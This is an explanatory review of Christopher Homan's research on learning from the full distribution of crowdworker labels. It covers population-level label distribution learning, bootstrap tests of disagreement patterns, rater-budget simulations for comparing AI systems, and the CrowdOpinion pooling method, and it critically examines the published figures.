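# Christopher Homan's work on learning from the full distribution of human labels

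## Why Homan treats human labels as samples of opinion

Christopher Homan is an associate professor of computer science at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT). He works on machine learning from human judgements, particularly what a model should learn when the people judging disagree.

In supervised learning, people label examples and a program learns from them to predict the labels of new examples. Each thing to be labeled, such as a tweet or an image paired with a proposed label, is called an item. The people are called annotators, and they are usually crowdworkers who earn a small fee per task. Since any one annotator may make a mistake or interpret an item unusually, dataset builders ask several, then normally reduce their answers to a single label. Homan and his co-authors instead keep all the answers, treat them as a small poll of a much larger population, and train the model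 to predict how that whole population would answer.

Homan's interest in label distributions grew out of applied work. His RIT staff page, *Christopher Homan*, lists collaborations with community health experts on suicide, intimate partner violence and labor, with a focus on under-resourced and hidden communities. *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame* (Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2022) uses the bootstrap, a method of repeated resampling, to test whether patterns of disagreement are real. Tharindu Cyril Weerasooriya, also at RIT, led two papers on prediction, with Homan as last author of both. *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues, 2023) introduced CrowdOpinion, which pools the labels of similar items. *Disagreement Matters* (Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues, 2023) introduced DisCo, a neural network that predicts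 each annotator's answer.

### Majority votes and error rates

Suppose five annotators label a post in which someone teases a friend about his cooking. Three call it harmless and two call it offensive. A majority vote labels the post "harmless", the same label it would get if all five had called it harmless. A model trained only on the majority labels cannot learn that readers disagreed about this post.

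*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still common to use three to five annotators per item. Dataset builders often combine the annotators' answers by vote before releasing a dataset, so its users can't recover the individual answers.

In the CrowdOpinion paper, Weerasooriya and colleagues reproduce three tweets that annotators labeled for whether the writer meant to offend. Most annotators saw no such intent, but a minority did. Abusers often word a post so that they can deny its meaning later, and a classifier trained without the minority labels will not learn to catch such posts. This is a good reason to distrust the majority, but a slightly odd one for Homan's purposes, because it defends the minority as possibly having the right answer. If the only concern is that majorities can be wrong,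 statisticians have had a way to address that since the 1970s.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, consider patient records in which several observers record the same fact about a patient, some err more than others, and the true answer is unavailable. Their model gives each observer a set of error rates, which describe how often that observer answers "b" when the truth is "a", for every pair of answers. The calculation starts with provisional true answers and uses them to estimate everyone's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for each patient, giving more weight to reliable observers. These two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

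This could overturn the vote on the cooking post. Suppose the model estimates from the annotators' other labels that the three who said "harmless" are right 60 percent of the time and the two who said "offensive" are right 90 percent of the time. The five answers then have probability 0.6³ × 0.1² = 0.00216 if the post is truly harmless and 0.4³ × 0.9² = 0.05184 if it is truly offensive. If the two true labels are equally common, the model returns "offensive" with probability 0.96.

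That number expresses confidence in a single true label, and the calculation never estimates the share of readers who would take offence. An annotator who sincerely disagrees with most others gets a high error rate. In the DisCo paper, Weerasooriya and colleagues complain that most models in this tradition learn to sort annotators into good and bad and so "resolve disagreement out of existence".

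### Predicting a distribution

In *Label Distribution Learning*, Geng (2014) changed the learning target to a distribution over labels. Each item x has a number between 0 and 1 for every possible label y, and an item's numbers add up to 1. A photograph of a face might be 0.7 surprise and 0.3 fear. Geng states that the 0.7 is the proportion that surprise accounts for in a full description of the face, not the probability that "surprise" is the correct label, since fear is correct too. The goal is to learn a function from items to these distributions. Ordinary single-label learning is the special case in which one label has a value of 1.

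Label distribution learning does not require a crowd of annotators. Several of Geng's datasets record how strongly yeast genes are expressed at successive points in time, and there the distribution is the measurement. But when a value of 0.7 means that seven out of ten annotators chose a label, ten other annotators might have given 0.5. Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020) criticize almost all earlier work in the field for treating observed distributions as accurate, when labels from crowdsourcing sites are most often samples from a larger pool of annotators. They add in *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning* that the pool itself may not represent the people whose opinions matter.

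They replace it with population-level learning. Its data come from a procedure that draws an item at random, draws an annotator at random from the population, independently of the item, and then draws that annotator's answer to the item. The item, annotator and answer are stored together. The last two draws are repeated for each answer the item needs, and the whole procedure is repeated for each item in the dataset. An item's empirical distribution is the share of its actual answers that each label receives. Its population distribution, which nobody observes, is the share each label would receive if every member of the population answered.

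The same idea appears in the 2022 paper as an interpretation of P(y | x), the probability of label y given item x. Homan and colleagues read it as the chance of drawing an annotator who answers y, whereas machine-learning researchers usually read it as uncertainty about the right answer. In their best example, annotators had to say whether pictures showed a muffin, and they split heavily between yes and no, with very few "don't know" answers. Homan and colleagues suggest this is because an American or Canadian muffin is sweet and like a cupcake, while a British one is a flat savory bread. Each annotator may be quite sure of the answer without noticing that the question is ambiguous, so estimating their error rates would not explain the disagreement.

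The procedure makes the generous assumption that every answer comes from a new annotator, whereas a real crowdworker labels many items and brings the same habits to all of them. Homan and his co-authors conceded this in 2022 but doubted that it mattered much in large datasets where each annotator sees few items. In later work, Pandita, Homan and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models, one of them deliberately worse, using toxicity ratings that crowdworkers had given in batches of 20 comments. Detecting the difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings when the simulation kept the batches together, compared with 500 when it ignored them.

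### Measuring the error of a prediction

The learner now needs a function h that turns an item into a distribution over labels, and a measure of how bad a given h is. Weerasooriya and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same labels it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

with the sum running over all labels y. It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they part. For P = (0.6, 0.4) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), with natural logarithms,

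0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.31 nats.

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms; in base 2, the same divergence is about 0.45 bits. The best h has the smallest average divergence over the items in the dataset.

The order of P and Q matters, and swapping the two distributions above lowers the result to about 0.23 nats. The 2020 definition puts the prediction first and the observed distribution second, which causes problems with small samples. If all five annotators say "harmless", the observed distribution is (1, 0). For a sensible prediction of (0.9, 0.1), the result is then infinite, because the formula divides 0.1 by zero. Geng put the observed distribution first, which gives only 0.11 nats for the same prediction. The CrowdOpinion paper uses Geng's order to score its predictions.

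A larger problem is that the definition's target is the population distribution, but the learner minimizes the difference between h and the sample, because only the sample is available. A model could therefore fit the observed labels perfectly and still be wrong about the population.

### How little five answers reveal

The error in an estimate of the population's opinion depends on the number of annotators. If a share p of the population would choose some label, and n annotators answer independently, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five annotators, 15 with ten, and 5 with a hundred.

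Suppose 60 percent of the population finds the cooking post harmless. A panel of five will split three to two in favor of "harmless" only 35 percent of the time. In 32 percent of panels the majority will say "offensive", and in 8 percent all five will say "harmless", so the labels will show no disagreement.

This problem is called label sparsity, and it gets worse with more label choices. One dataset in the DisCo experiments has 28 emotion labels for Reddit comments and an average of four annotators per comment. If each annotator gives one label, at least 24 of the 28 labels get no votes on a typical comment, whatever the population thinks. Weerasooriya and colleagues call the usual 3 to 10 annotators far too few to represent a population. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), who are outside Homan's group, agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, they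 say each item needs dozens of annotators, if not hundreds.

Homan and colleagues at Google also treated safety ratings for chatbots as samples of opinion in *DICES Dataset* (2023), which keeps the ratings as distributions across demographic groups. In one part of the dataset, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations. With that many raters, it is possible to see how the result depends on who is asked. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation mentioning lynching that 61 of 104 American raters called unsafe and 35 called safe, while the rest were unsure. Of the 25 White raters, 36 percent called it unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters. Because these groups are small, the difference has a standard error of roughly 14 points, but a pool with a different racial mix could plausibly have produced the opposite majority.

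### Carelessness and the population

One objection is that some labels don't express an opinion, because the annotator misread the question or clicked through it to get paid. A method that preserves all disagreement also preserves these labels.

Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *Scaling and Disagreements*, describe a collection of texts in which players of an online game marked what phrases refer to. Players gave more than one interpretation for 64.3 percent of the phrases, but genuine ambiguity in the language accounts for disagreement on only about 10 percent. Carelessness and interface problems explain part of the rest. The researchers also found that a technique for discounting uncertain items helped where labels overlapped but failed where annotators differed in outlook, so the kind of disagreement in a dataset matters in practice.

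Weerasooriya and colleagues acknowledge in the DisCo paper that their approach ignores the "near-certainty that some annotators are unreliable". They defend it as a "transparent, data-conservative approach to preserving annotator information", in contrast to the usual practice of settling disagreements before learning begins.

This is a persuasive argument for keeping every answer. Anyone who has all the answers can filter them later, and a filter that removes people for departing from the consensus will remove sincere dissenters along with careless annotators. It is a much weaker argument for reading the predictions as opinions, because the sampling procedure draws annotators' answers, including their mistakes. Suppose one answer in ten is a random click between two labels. An opinion that 40 percent of people hold will then appear in 41 percent of answers, which hardly matters, but one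 that 5 percent hold will appear in 9.5 percent, nearly double. Asking more annotators does not help, because the population distribution itself includes the random clicks. The distortion is proportionally worst for small minorities, whose views the method is supposed to protect.

Whether the objection is decisive depends on what the annotators were asked to do. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys what people believe, from prescriptive annotation, which has people apply one rule, such as a platform's content policy. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.78 in the second group, which had detailed guidelines on what counts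 as hate speech, and 0.15 in the third, which had only a short definition.

Much of the disagreement therefore came from the instructions rather than the posts. Homan's approach fits the descriptive case, where a 60–40 split is evidence of how people's opinions differ. Under a detailed rule, the same split means that some annotators misapplied the rule or that it was badly written, and a model that accurately predicts the split is predicting mistakes. Röttger and colleagues warn that even in the descriptive case, a difference in belief and an error can look the same in the data.

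Not all of Homan's own test data fit the descriptive approach. In one set, which the 2020 paper and both 2023 papers use, ten crowdworkers decide whether each tweet about work takes the first-, second- or third-person point of view. Some tweets will be unclear, but when annotators disagree over a question like this, haste or confusion is a likelier explanation than a difference in values.

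## Testing whether patterns of disagreement are real

With only five answers per item, two groups of items can show different patterns of disagreement by chance. One set of pictures may look contentious only because its annotators happened to be people who tend to say no. In 2022 Homan and colleagues compared the usual search for meaning in such patterns to "a high-tech form of tea-leaf-reading" and proposed a way to test whether the differences are larger than sampling alone would produce.

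### The CATS4ML data

The data came from CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), a contest run by Google researchers. Contestants searched a public image collection for pictures that a classifier would confidently get wrong and a person would not (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021, *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*). Each entry paired an image with a proposed label, such as "muffin", and scored points if human raters disagreed with the machine about whether the label applied.

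Homan and colleagues used 6,393 of these pairs, in 23 label classes including "bird" and "Thanksgiving". Five annotators judged each pair and answered Yes, No or Don't know. Each pair also had a machine score of 1 or 0, which recorded whether a Google classifier had assigned the label. Contestants had only partial success, since the human vote contradicted the machine on 57 percent of the 6,007 pairs where the Yes and No votes weren't tied.

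Five annotators each answer Yes, No or Don't know for a pair, and the pattern of their answers is the count of each, for example three Yes, two No and no Don't know. With q possible answers and r annotators, the number of possible patterns is C(q + r − 1, q − 1), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Here q = 3 and r = 5, so there are C(7, 2) = 21 patterns. The formula printed in the paper has r − 1 in place of q − 1, which would give 35, but the paper's text and calculations use 21.

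### Three ways to redraw the sample

The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population and draws new samples from it, with replacement, to see how much a result varies. Homan and colleagues compare three versions of the bootstrap.

The naive bootstrap resamples only the items. It draws 6,393 pairs at random, with replacement, from the original 6,393, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each pair keeps its original five answers.

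The collapsed bootstrap redraws the annotators too. A pair with three Yes and two No answers gets five new answers, each with a 0.6 chance of being Yes, so it comes out as five Yes with probability 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08. Since there are only 21 patterns, a computer can calculate these chances exactly instead of simulating them. For m items, the collapsed distribution is the average

F(y\*) = (1/m) Σ Fᵢ(y\*),

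where Fᵢ(y\*) is the chance that five draws from item i's answers produce the pattern y\*. New samples then come directly from F.

Redrawing from the observed answers fails for a pair with five Yes answers, because every redraw gives five Yes again, as if nobody in the population could answer otherwise. The smoothed bootstrap therefore adds one to each count before redrawing. The counts for Yes, No and Don't know go from 5, 0 and 0 to 6, 1 and 1, so the chance of drawing a Yes is 6/8 and the chance of five Yes again is (6/8)⁵ ≈ 0.24. This is a lot of smoothing, since it adds three invented answers to five real ones. Adding 0.5 to each count instead would raise the chance of five Yes to 0.43.

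The choice of bootstrap has little effect on a plurality vote but a large one on stricter rules. These are the numbers of pairs that count as Yes under each rule:

| Rule | Observed | Collapsed | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More Yes than No | 3,576 | 3,599 | 3,614 |
| Majority Yes | 3,387 | 3,398 | 3,349 |
| At least four Yes | 3,011 | 3,040 | 2,856 |
| All five Yes | 2,487 | 2,692 | 1,868 |

A dataset builder who keeps only unanimous items relies heavily on which five people happened to answer. However, the increase from 2,487 unanimous pairs to 2,692 is an artifact of the collapsed bootstrap. All the unanimous pairs stay unanimous under this method, and about 200 pairs with a dissenting answer become unanimous by chance.

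The smoothed column doesn't match the described method. Adding one to each count would leave only about 660 unanimous Yes pairs. Adding 0.2 gives almost exactly the published figures of 1,868 for unanimous Yes and 848 for unanimous No. Homan and colleagues seem to have smoothed these counts much more lightly than they say, and it is unclear whether they did the same in their hypothesis tests.

### The hypothesis test

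The null hypothesis is that every pair's pattern comes from the same distribution, F_D, whatever its label class or machine score. The alternative is that each group has a distribution of its own. To compare them, Homan and colleagues draw a sample D\* for each of the s groups and calculate

log F_D(D\*₁) + log F_D(D\*₂) + … + log F_D(D\*ₛ).

Each term is a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that F_D would produce that sample. Suppose half of all pairs are unanimous Yes and half are unanimous No. Ten pairs drawn from this mixture split five and five with probability 0.25, but all ten are Yes with probability 0.001. A class made up only of unanimous Yes pairs is therefore very unlikely under the pooled distribution.

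Repeating the calculation on 100,000 samples drawn from F_D gives a curve of typical values under the null hypothesis. A second curve comes from samples drawn from each group's own distribution but still scored against F_D. If the groups really differ, these samples fit F_D badly and the second curve lies to the left of the first.

An ordinary p-value is the share of null samples at least as extreme as the actual data. Homan and colleagues argue that this ignores chance variation in the actual data. They find the point where the null and alternative curves cross and report the area of the null curve beyond it. This is usually more cautious. If the curves are bell-shaped, equally wide and two standard deviations apart, the ordinary p-value for data at the center of the alternative curve is 0.023, while the crossing-point method gives 0.16. But a threshold of 0.05 no longer gives a 5 percent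 rate of false alarms, so these p-values aren't comparable with those of other tests.

### Machine scores and label classes

For the split by machine score, the p-value is 0.00003 with the naive bootstrap, 0.003 with the collapsed bootstrap and 0.3 with the smoothed bootstrap. Halving the smoothing constant lowers the smoothed bootstrap's p-value to 0.18. Homan and colleagues conclude that the result depends on how one models the variation.

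The paper's vote counts suggest that the difference is real. Leaving out ties, people voted Yes on 62 percent of the pairs with a machine score of 0 and on 55 percent of those with a score of 1, a gap of more than five standard errors. The contest would produce such a gap because contestants were looking for pairs where people and the machine disagree. The naive bootstrap may also be better than its name suggests, because the observed patterns already vary with which annotators happened to answer, and redrawing the annotators counts that variation twice.

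The split by label class is much clearer, with p below 0.00001 under all three bootstraps. Homan and colleagues then tested each of the 23 classes separately under each bootstrap. This made 69 tests, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by 69. Nine classes remained significant under the smoothed bootstrap: muffin, canoe, chopsticks, chef, athlete, lipstick, smile, coach and child.

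They suggest using these p-values instead of distance measures such as KL divergence, which don't account for sample size. "Teacher" is the third most unusual class by KL divergence but only the fourteenth by the smoothed test. The class is very small, and small classes often look unusual by chance. Large classes have the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

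Another test used entropy, which is zero when all answers are the same and grows as they spread out. The p-value for average entropy across classes was below 0.00001 with the naive bootstrap, 0.16 with the collapsed one and 0.0095 with the smoothed one. Homan and colleagues attribute the collapsed result to unanimous items, which always stay unanimous when redrawn and so make the redrawn data show more agreement than they should.

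### What the muffins show

"Muffin" ranks as the most unusual class under all three bootstraps. Homan and colleagues' explanation is that the word means different foods in North America and Britain. This is appealing, but they didn't test it, and the test they ran used no information about where the annotators lived. They say that rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't support any positive conclusion about what the distributions are like, let alone about why people differ.

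A later study gives a reason to doubt the explanation. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected new answers to 10,668 pairs from the same contest. Seven American, seven Indian and five Canadian raters judged each pair, and a second group then judged most of the pairs using a differently worded question. For 428 of the 539 muffin pairs, at least two-thirds of the answers were No. Only 17 percent of the muffin pairs had no clear answer, compared with 38 percent of all pairs. Muffins may therefore stand out mostly because contestants submitted so many things that resemble muffins but aren't. By contrast, more than half of the "bird" pairs had no clear answer, yet "bird" was not among the nine significant classes in 2022. The 2022 test detects any departure from the pooled distribution, including one that comes only from a different share of No answers.

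Parrish and colleagues found that location had a statistically significant but small effect. After they accounted for individual raters' habits, location alone explained about 1 percent of the remaining variation in answers, compared with 6 percent for the label and 8 percent for the wording of the task. They had no British raters, so the muffin theory remains untested.

Their study also shows that the assumption of independent annotators can fail badly. The first round had 41 raters, who judged an average of 4,726 pairs each. If the original annotators worked in a similar way, one person's habit of answering No when unsure about a muffin could recur across hundreds of pairs, and the 2022 p-values would be too small. Homan and colleagues also had not shown that their bootstraps are consistent, meaning that the estimates approach the true population values as the sample grows.

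### Comparing two AI systems

The 2022 test compares parts of one dataset. A more common question is whether one AI system really beats another when both are judged against human answers. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) adapted the bootstrap to this question for cases where the human answers vary and both systems' outputs may too.

They built a simulator that generates 1,000 items with five numerical responses each from the humans, system A and system B. System A has the same response distribution as the humans, while system B's average response to each item is off by a random amount. To represent the null hypothesis, the simulator mixes the two systems' responses and redraws both sets from the mixture. Because the underlying distributions are known, the simulator can also generate fresh test sets and calculate the p-value that a single test set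 should give.

Wein and colleagues compared six ways of resampling and eight metrics. When B was only slightly worse than A, redrawing items and keeping all five responses gave a p-value within 0.002 of the true one. Using a single fixed response per item gave an error of 0.063, larger than the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Both figures are best cases, because the researchers report each method's error using the metric that worked best for it. They recommend redrawing items and keeping all the responses, which is the naive bootstrap of 2022. For the same small difference between A and B, this method also did better than redrawing both items and responses, both in the simulation and in a version fitted to real toxicity ratings.

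### More raters or more items

A fixed budget can pay for many items with few raters each or for few items with many raters. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted the simulator to existing datasets of numerical ratings and varied the number of items and the number of raters per item. For many common metrics, five to ten responses per item were not enough for reliable significance testing. With 1,000 items and mean absolute error as the metric, it took at least 25 raters per item to show that the better system was better, for a total of at least 25,000 ratings, far more than most test sets contain.

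Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, did the same for categorical answers, with a more encouraging result. They simulated budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, using distributions fitted to five sets of real answers. System B was again a deliberately worsened copy of A. Their metrics included accuracy, which compares plurality votes, and total variation, which measures the distance between whole label distributions. The table gives the smallest budget that separated the systems at p ≤ 0.05 and the number of raters per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

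| Data | Accuracy: ratings (raters per item) | Total variation: ratings (raters per item) | Items in the total variation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | about 8 |
| DICES chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | about 6 |
| D3code offensiveness | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | about 7 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | about 6 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | about 1 |

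Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend using more items to measure agreement with the majority and more raters to measure the range of opinion. They say about 1,000 ratings can be enough, often with more than ten raters per item.

The last column of the table is a reason for caution because dividing the ratings by the raters leaves only one to eight items. A real system may handle most posts well and fail on sarcasm, and a test with six posts could easily miss that. The table lists only the best number of raters for each budget, so smaller numbers may also pass. The headline results also assume a fairly large gap between the systems, and smaller gaps need more ratings. Pandita and colleagues note that they tried only one kind of error and did not check their results by collecting new data, which their lab could not afford.

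Adding more raters per item doesn't steadily improve comparisons between systems. In one simulation with a total of 2,500 toxicity ratings, comparing systems by total variation identified the better one 86 percent of the time with one rater per item, 77 percent with 25 and 87 percent with 250. For accuracy, the figure fell from 86 percent with one rater to 23 percent with 250, when only ten items remained. This may explain why *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), an analysis of real ratings, found more stable results with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. That analysis had only three ratings per item, too few to test the larger panels that Homan's group recommends.

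All these simulations by Homan's group treated the answers to different items as independent. In 2026 Pandita and colleagues kept track of individual raters in the DICES data, and the p-value for accuracy with 5,000 ratings rose from 0.019 to 0.045. When they made the two systems more alike, accuracy did not distinguish them at any budget up to 50,000 ratings, but a metric that compares whole label distributions did with 2,500 ratings and 100 raters per item.

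## Pooling the labels of similar items in CrowdOpinion

Training sets need thousands of items, and paying a hundred people to label each one is rarely possible. Pooling gets larger samples without hiring more annotators by combining the labels of items that people seem to answer in the same way.

Suppose five annotators judge each of three teasing posts and split 4–1, 3–2 and 4–1 between "harmless" and "offensive". The 15 pooled labels split 11–4, so each post receives the distribution (0.73, 0.27). If the population would split the same way on all three posts, pooling reduces the standard error of each estimated share from about 20 percentage points to 11.

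If the posts differ, pooling replaces some of the random error with bias. With these numbers, pooling improves the estimate for a post only if its population share lies within about 16 percentage points of the pool's average. For a post that readers find much more offensive than the others, its own five labels would give a better estimate.

### From clusters to neighborhoods

*Learning to Predict Population-Level Label Distributions* (Liu, Venkatachalam et al., 2019) introduced this approach for datasets with five to ten labels per item. The method clusters items with similar label distributions, ignoring their text, and gives every item in a cluster the same pooled distribution. Tong Liu was Homan's doctoral student, and Liu's dissertation, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning From Crowdsourcing and Social Media* (2020), covers experiments on posts about work and about suicide prevention.

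Clustering by labels alone can produce biased averages because the same labels determine both which posts are grouped together and the group's average. Suppose 60 percent of the population would find each of 1,000 posts harmless. With five annotators per post, about 259 posts will split 4–1 for "harmless" by chance. A cluster of those posts has nearly 1,300 labels and an apparent standard error of about one percentage point, but its average of 80 percent is 20 points too high. A broader cluster that included the 3–2 and 2–3 posts would have an average closer to the true 60 percent.

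In 2020 Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan proposed neighborhood-based pooling, which gives each item its own pool of every item whose label distribution is within a chosen KL divergence, r, of that item's. An item at the edge of a cluster therefore doesn't have to be pooled with items on the far side.

Choosing r is difficult because a close fit doesn't prove that a pool is good. When r is zero, each item keeps only its own labels, so the "pooled" distribution fits them perfectly. Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan therefore checked the fit with simulated samples. If a pooled distribution is right, five labels drawn from it at random should differ from it about as much as the item's five real labels do.

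### CrowdOpinion's two stages

CrowdOpinion also uses the text of the posts. This may help, because Weerasooriya and colleagues found that disagreement on Facebook depends on the topic. Of the 100 posts with the most varied reactions, 52 were about politics. Of the 100 with the least varied reactions, one was about politics and 46 were about sports. Clustering by text also avoids the circularity of clustering by labels, because a post's wording doesn't depend on which annotators happened to answer.

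In the first stage, a pretrained language model turns each post into a list of 384 numbers, xᵢ, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. CrowdOpinion joins these to the post's observed label distribution, yᵢ, and clusters the posts on the combined list

(w · xᵢ, (1 − w) · yᵢ).

The weight w sets how much the text counts. At w = 0 the method uses only labels, as Liu and colleagues did, and at w = 1 it uses only text. Weerasooriya and colleagues also tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each post then receives ŷᵢ, the average label distribution of its cluster.

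In the second stage, a convolutional neural network learns to predict ŷᵢ from the text. Once trained, it needs no labels to make a prediction for a new post.

The researchers compared five ways of forming the pools:

- K-means assigns each item to the nearest of several cluster centers.
- A Gaussian mixture model treats the clusters as overlapping bell-shaped clouds.
- A finite multinomial mixture model gives each cluster its own set of label probabilities.
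- Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a method for finding topics in documents, lets an item belong partly to several clusters.
- Neighborhood-based pooling works as in 2020, but with the text included in the distance.

The first four methods used between 4 and 40 clusters. With 1,000 training posts and 35 clusters, the average pool has about 29 posts, or about 290 labels if ten people annotated each post. The printed formula for neighborhood-based pooling applies KL divergence to the numbers that represent the text as well. KL divergence is defined only for probabilities, but numbers of this kind can be negative. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers dealt with that.

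### Results against training on raw labels

The experiments used 2,000 posts from each of four collections, half for training and a quarter for testing. One collection, the Jobs tweets, has three sets of labels, which makes six datasets in total. Ten crowdworkers answered each of the three Jobs questions, about the tweet's point of view, the person's employment status and any job event, such as being hired or complaining about work. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments labeled for emotion. For the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), annotators judged whether the writer of a post meant to offend. The Facebook labels are users' reactions rather than hired annotators' answers, and they exclude "like", which far outnumbers the other reactions.

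The main baseline is the same neural network trained on the unpooled label distributions. The table gives the KL divergence (lower is better) between predicted and observed distributions on the test posts. The pooled column shows the best result from 25 combinations of clustering method and w.

| Dataset | Label choices | Annotators per item | Raw | Best pooled | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
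| Jobs, point of view | 5 | 10 | 1.092 | 0.427 | 0.86 |
| Jobs, employment status | 5 | 10 | 1.088 | 0.499 | 1.02 |
| Jobs, job events | 12 | 10 | 1.462 | 0.823 | 1.49 |
| GoEmotions | 28 | 4 on average | 2.011 | 1.987 | 2.47 |
| SBIC | 4 | 3 on average | 0.889 | 0.857 | 1.04 |
| Facebook | 5 | 862 on average | 0.857 | 0.680 | 0.83 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that clustering "universally improves" the prediction of distributions. The improvement is large on the Jobs tweets but tiny on GoEmotions and SBIC, which have the fewest annotators per item and should need pooling most. On SBIC, 17 of the 25 pooled settings did worse than the raw baseline.

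The last column, which is not in the paper, casts doubt on the large improvements too. It gives an estimated score for a model that ignores the post and gives every label the same share. For k labels, that score is ln k minus the average entropy of the observed distributions, which the paper reports. If the paper's KL scores are in nats, as its entropies appear to be, the raw baseline did worse than this on Facebook and on two of the Jobs questions. On employment status, it still chose the most common label for 80 percent of tweets. The most likely explanation is that the network was overconfident and gave almost no share to labels that some annotators chose. Pooling would help such a network by making its training targets less extreme, even if the pooled posts had little in common.

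The Facebook result supports the same conclusion. Each post has at least 50 reactions, and some have more than 71,000. With the average of 862 independent reactions, the standard error is below two percentage points. These distributions are not sparse, so the drop from 0.857 to 0.680 must have another cause.

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) later measured how much softer targets help by themselves. The experiment used 3,113 pairs of sentences, and 100 annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A model trained on majority labels had a KL divergence of 0.226. Spreading the same fraction of every majority label's weight equally across the three answers reduced this to 0.175, and training on all 100 annotators' answers reduced it to 0.136. More than half of the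 improvement therefore required no information about which items people disagreed on. CrowdOpinion's experiments included neither this kind of comparison nor one with randomly formed pools.

Kohli also found that a model can learn well from sparse labels without pooling. A model trained on three randomly chosen labels per item achieved 81 percent of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 labels gave. A network trained on many similar texts already averages over their labels as it learns. However, Kohli's network was larger than CrowdOpinion's and had already been trained on a similar task, and Kohli used all 100 labels to decide when to stop training. A smaller model might therefore still benefit from explicit pools.

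### Does mixing text and labels help?

Weerasooriya and colleagues describe clustering on text and labels together as their main technical innovation. Their published results don't show that it helps, and the two tables of scores are inconsistent with each other.

For each dataset, the main text gives one score at w = 0 and one at a higher w, while the appendix gives the scores for all 25 settings. For all three Jobs questions and SBIC, the two scores in the main text are swapped in the appendix. For employment status, for example, the main text reports 0.510 with labels only and 0.499 with a quarter of the weight on text, and the appendix reports the reverse.

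According to the appendix, no mixture of text and labels was the sole best setting on any dataset. Labels alone did best on employment status, GoEmotions and SBIC, and text alone did best on point of view and job events. On Facebook, two mixtures tied with labels alone at 0.680. If the main text is right instead, a mixture did best on employment status, but only by 0.011.

The researchers acknowledge that w made little difference and call this "certainly a negative result" on whether to combine text and labels. They also see something positive in it, since either text or labels alone seems to be enough to form useful clusters. But if very different clusters work equally well, the benefit may come from the averaging rather than the similarity of the posts. All 25 settings on Facebook scored between 0.680 and 0.707.

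A closer fit to the observed labels in the first stage also did not reliably lead to better predictions in the second. Neighborhood-based pooling had the closest fit on five of the six datasets, but the models trained on its pools never had the lowest KL divergence.

The results for accuracy, the share of posts for which the model's top label is correct, are mixed. The best pooled model was more accurate than the same network trained on majority labels on point of view (90 percent versus 70) and employment status (90 percent versus 81). It gained less than one point on Facebook and lost half a point on job events. On GoEmotions, training on raw labels reached 98.7 percent and pooling reached 95.0 percent, far above the 65.2 percent of the best earlier system that the researchers cite. Such high accuracy is hard to reconcile with the KL scores, which imply that the models gave the emotions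 annotators chose a typical probability of only about 6 percent.

At least one set of SBIC results must be wrong, because the five scores for LDA clustering are identical in the appendix's KL and accuracy tables, down to the margins of error. The main text takes its SBIC accuracy from the LDA row.

### When pooling erases a reaction

Pooling can greatly change the prediction for a single post even when average scores hardly change. One Facebook post reported that a child had been "taken into water" about 15 hours earlier and that the search was now a recovery effort. It drew 795 "sad" reactions. A model that clustered posts by their labels alone predicted a 0.910 share for "sad", while two models that gave weight to the text predicted 0.165 and 0.126. Posts with similar wording can provoke quite different reactions, and pooling them hid the high share of "sad" reactions to this one.

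It is unclear how often this happens. Weerasooriya and colleagues chose the example from the posts that a labels-only model had predicted best, so the other models were likely to look worse on it.

The researchers also discuss a joke about the Ku Klux Klan that had only one annotator, who thought the writer probably did not mean to offend. The model gave some weight to "intended", and the researchers count this in its favor because it matches their own judgment. That is an odd standard for a method meant to predict what a population would say, since the relevant evidence would be answers from more annotators.

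### Scoring against small samples

On every dataset except Facebook, predictions are scored against only a few labels per post, which are as noisy as the labels that pooling is supposed to improve on. If 60 percent of the population finds a post harmless, the perfect prediction of (0.6, 0.4) still has an average KL divergence of 0.12 nats from the labels of five random annotators and about 0.05 nats from those of ten.

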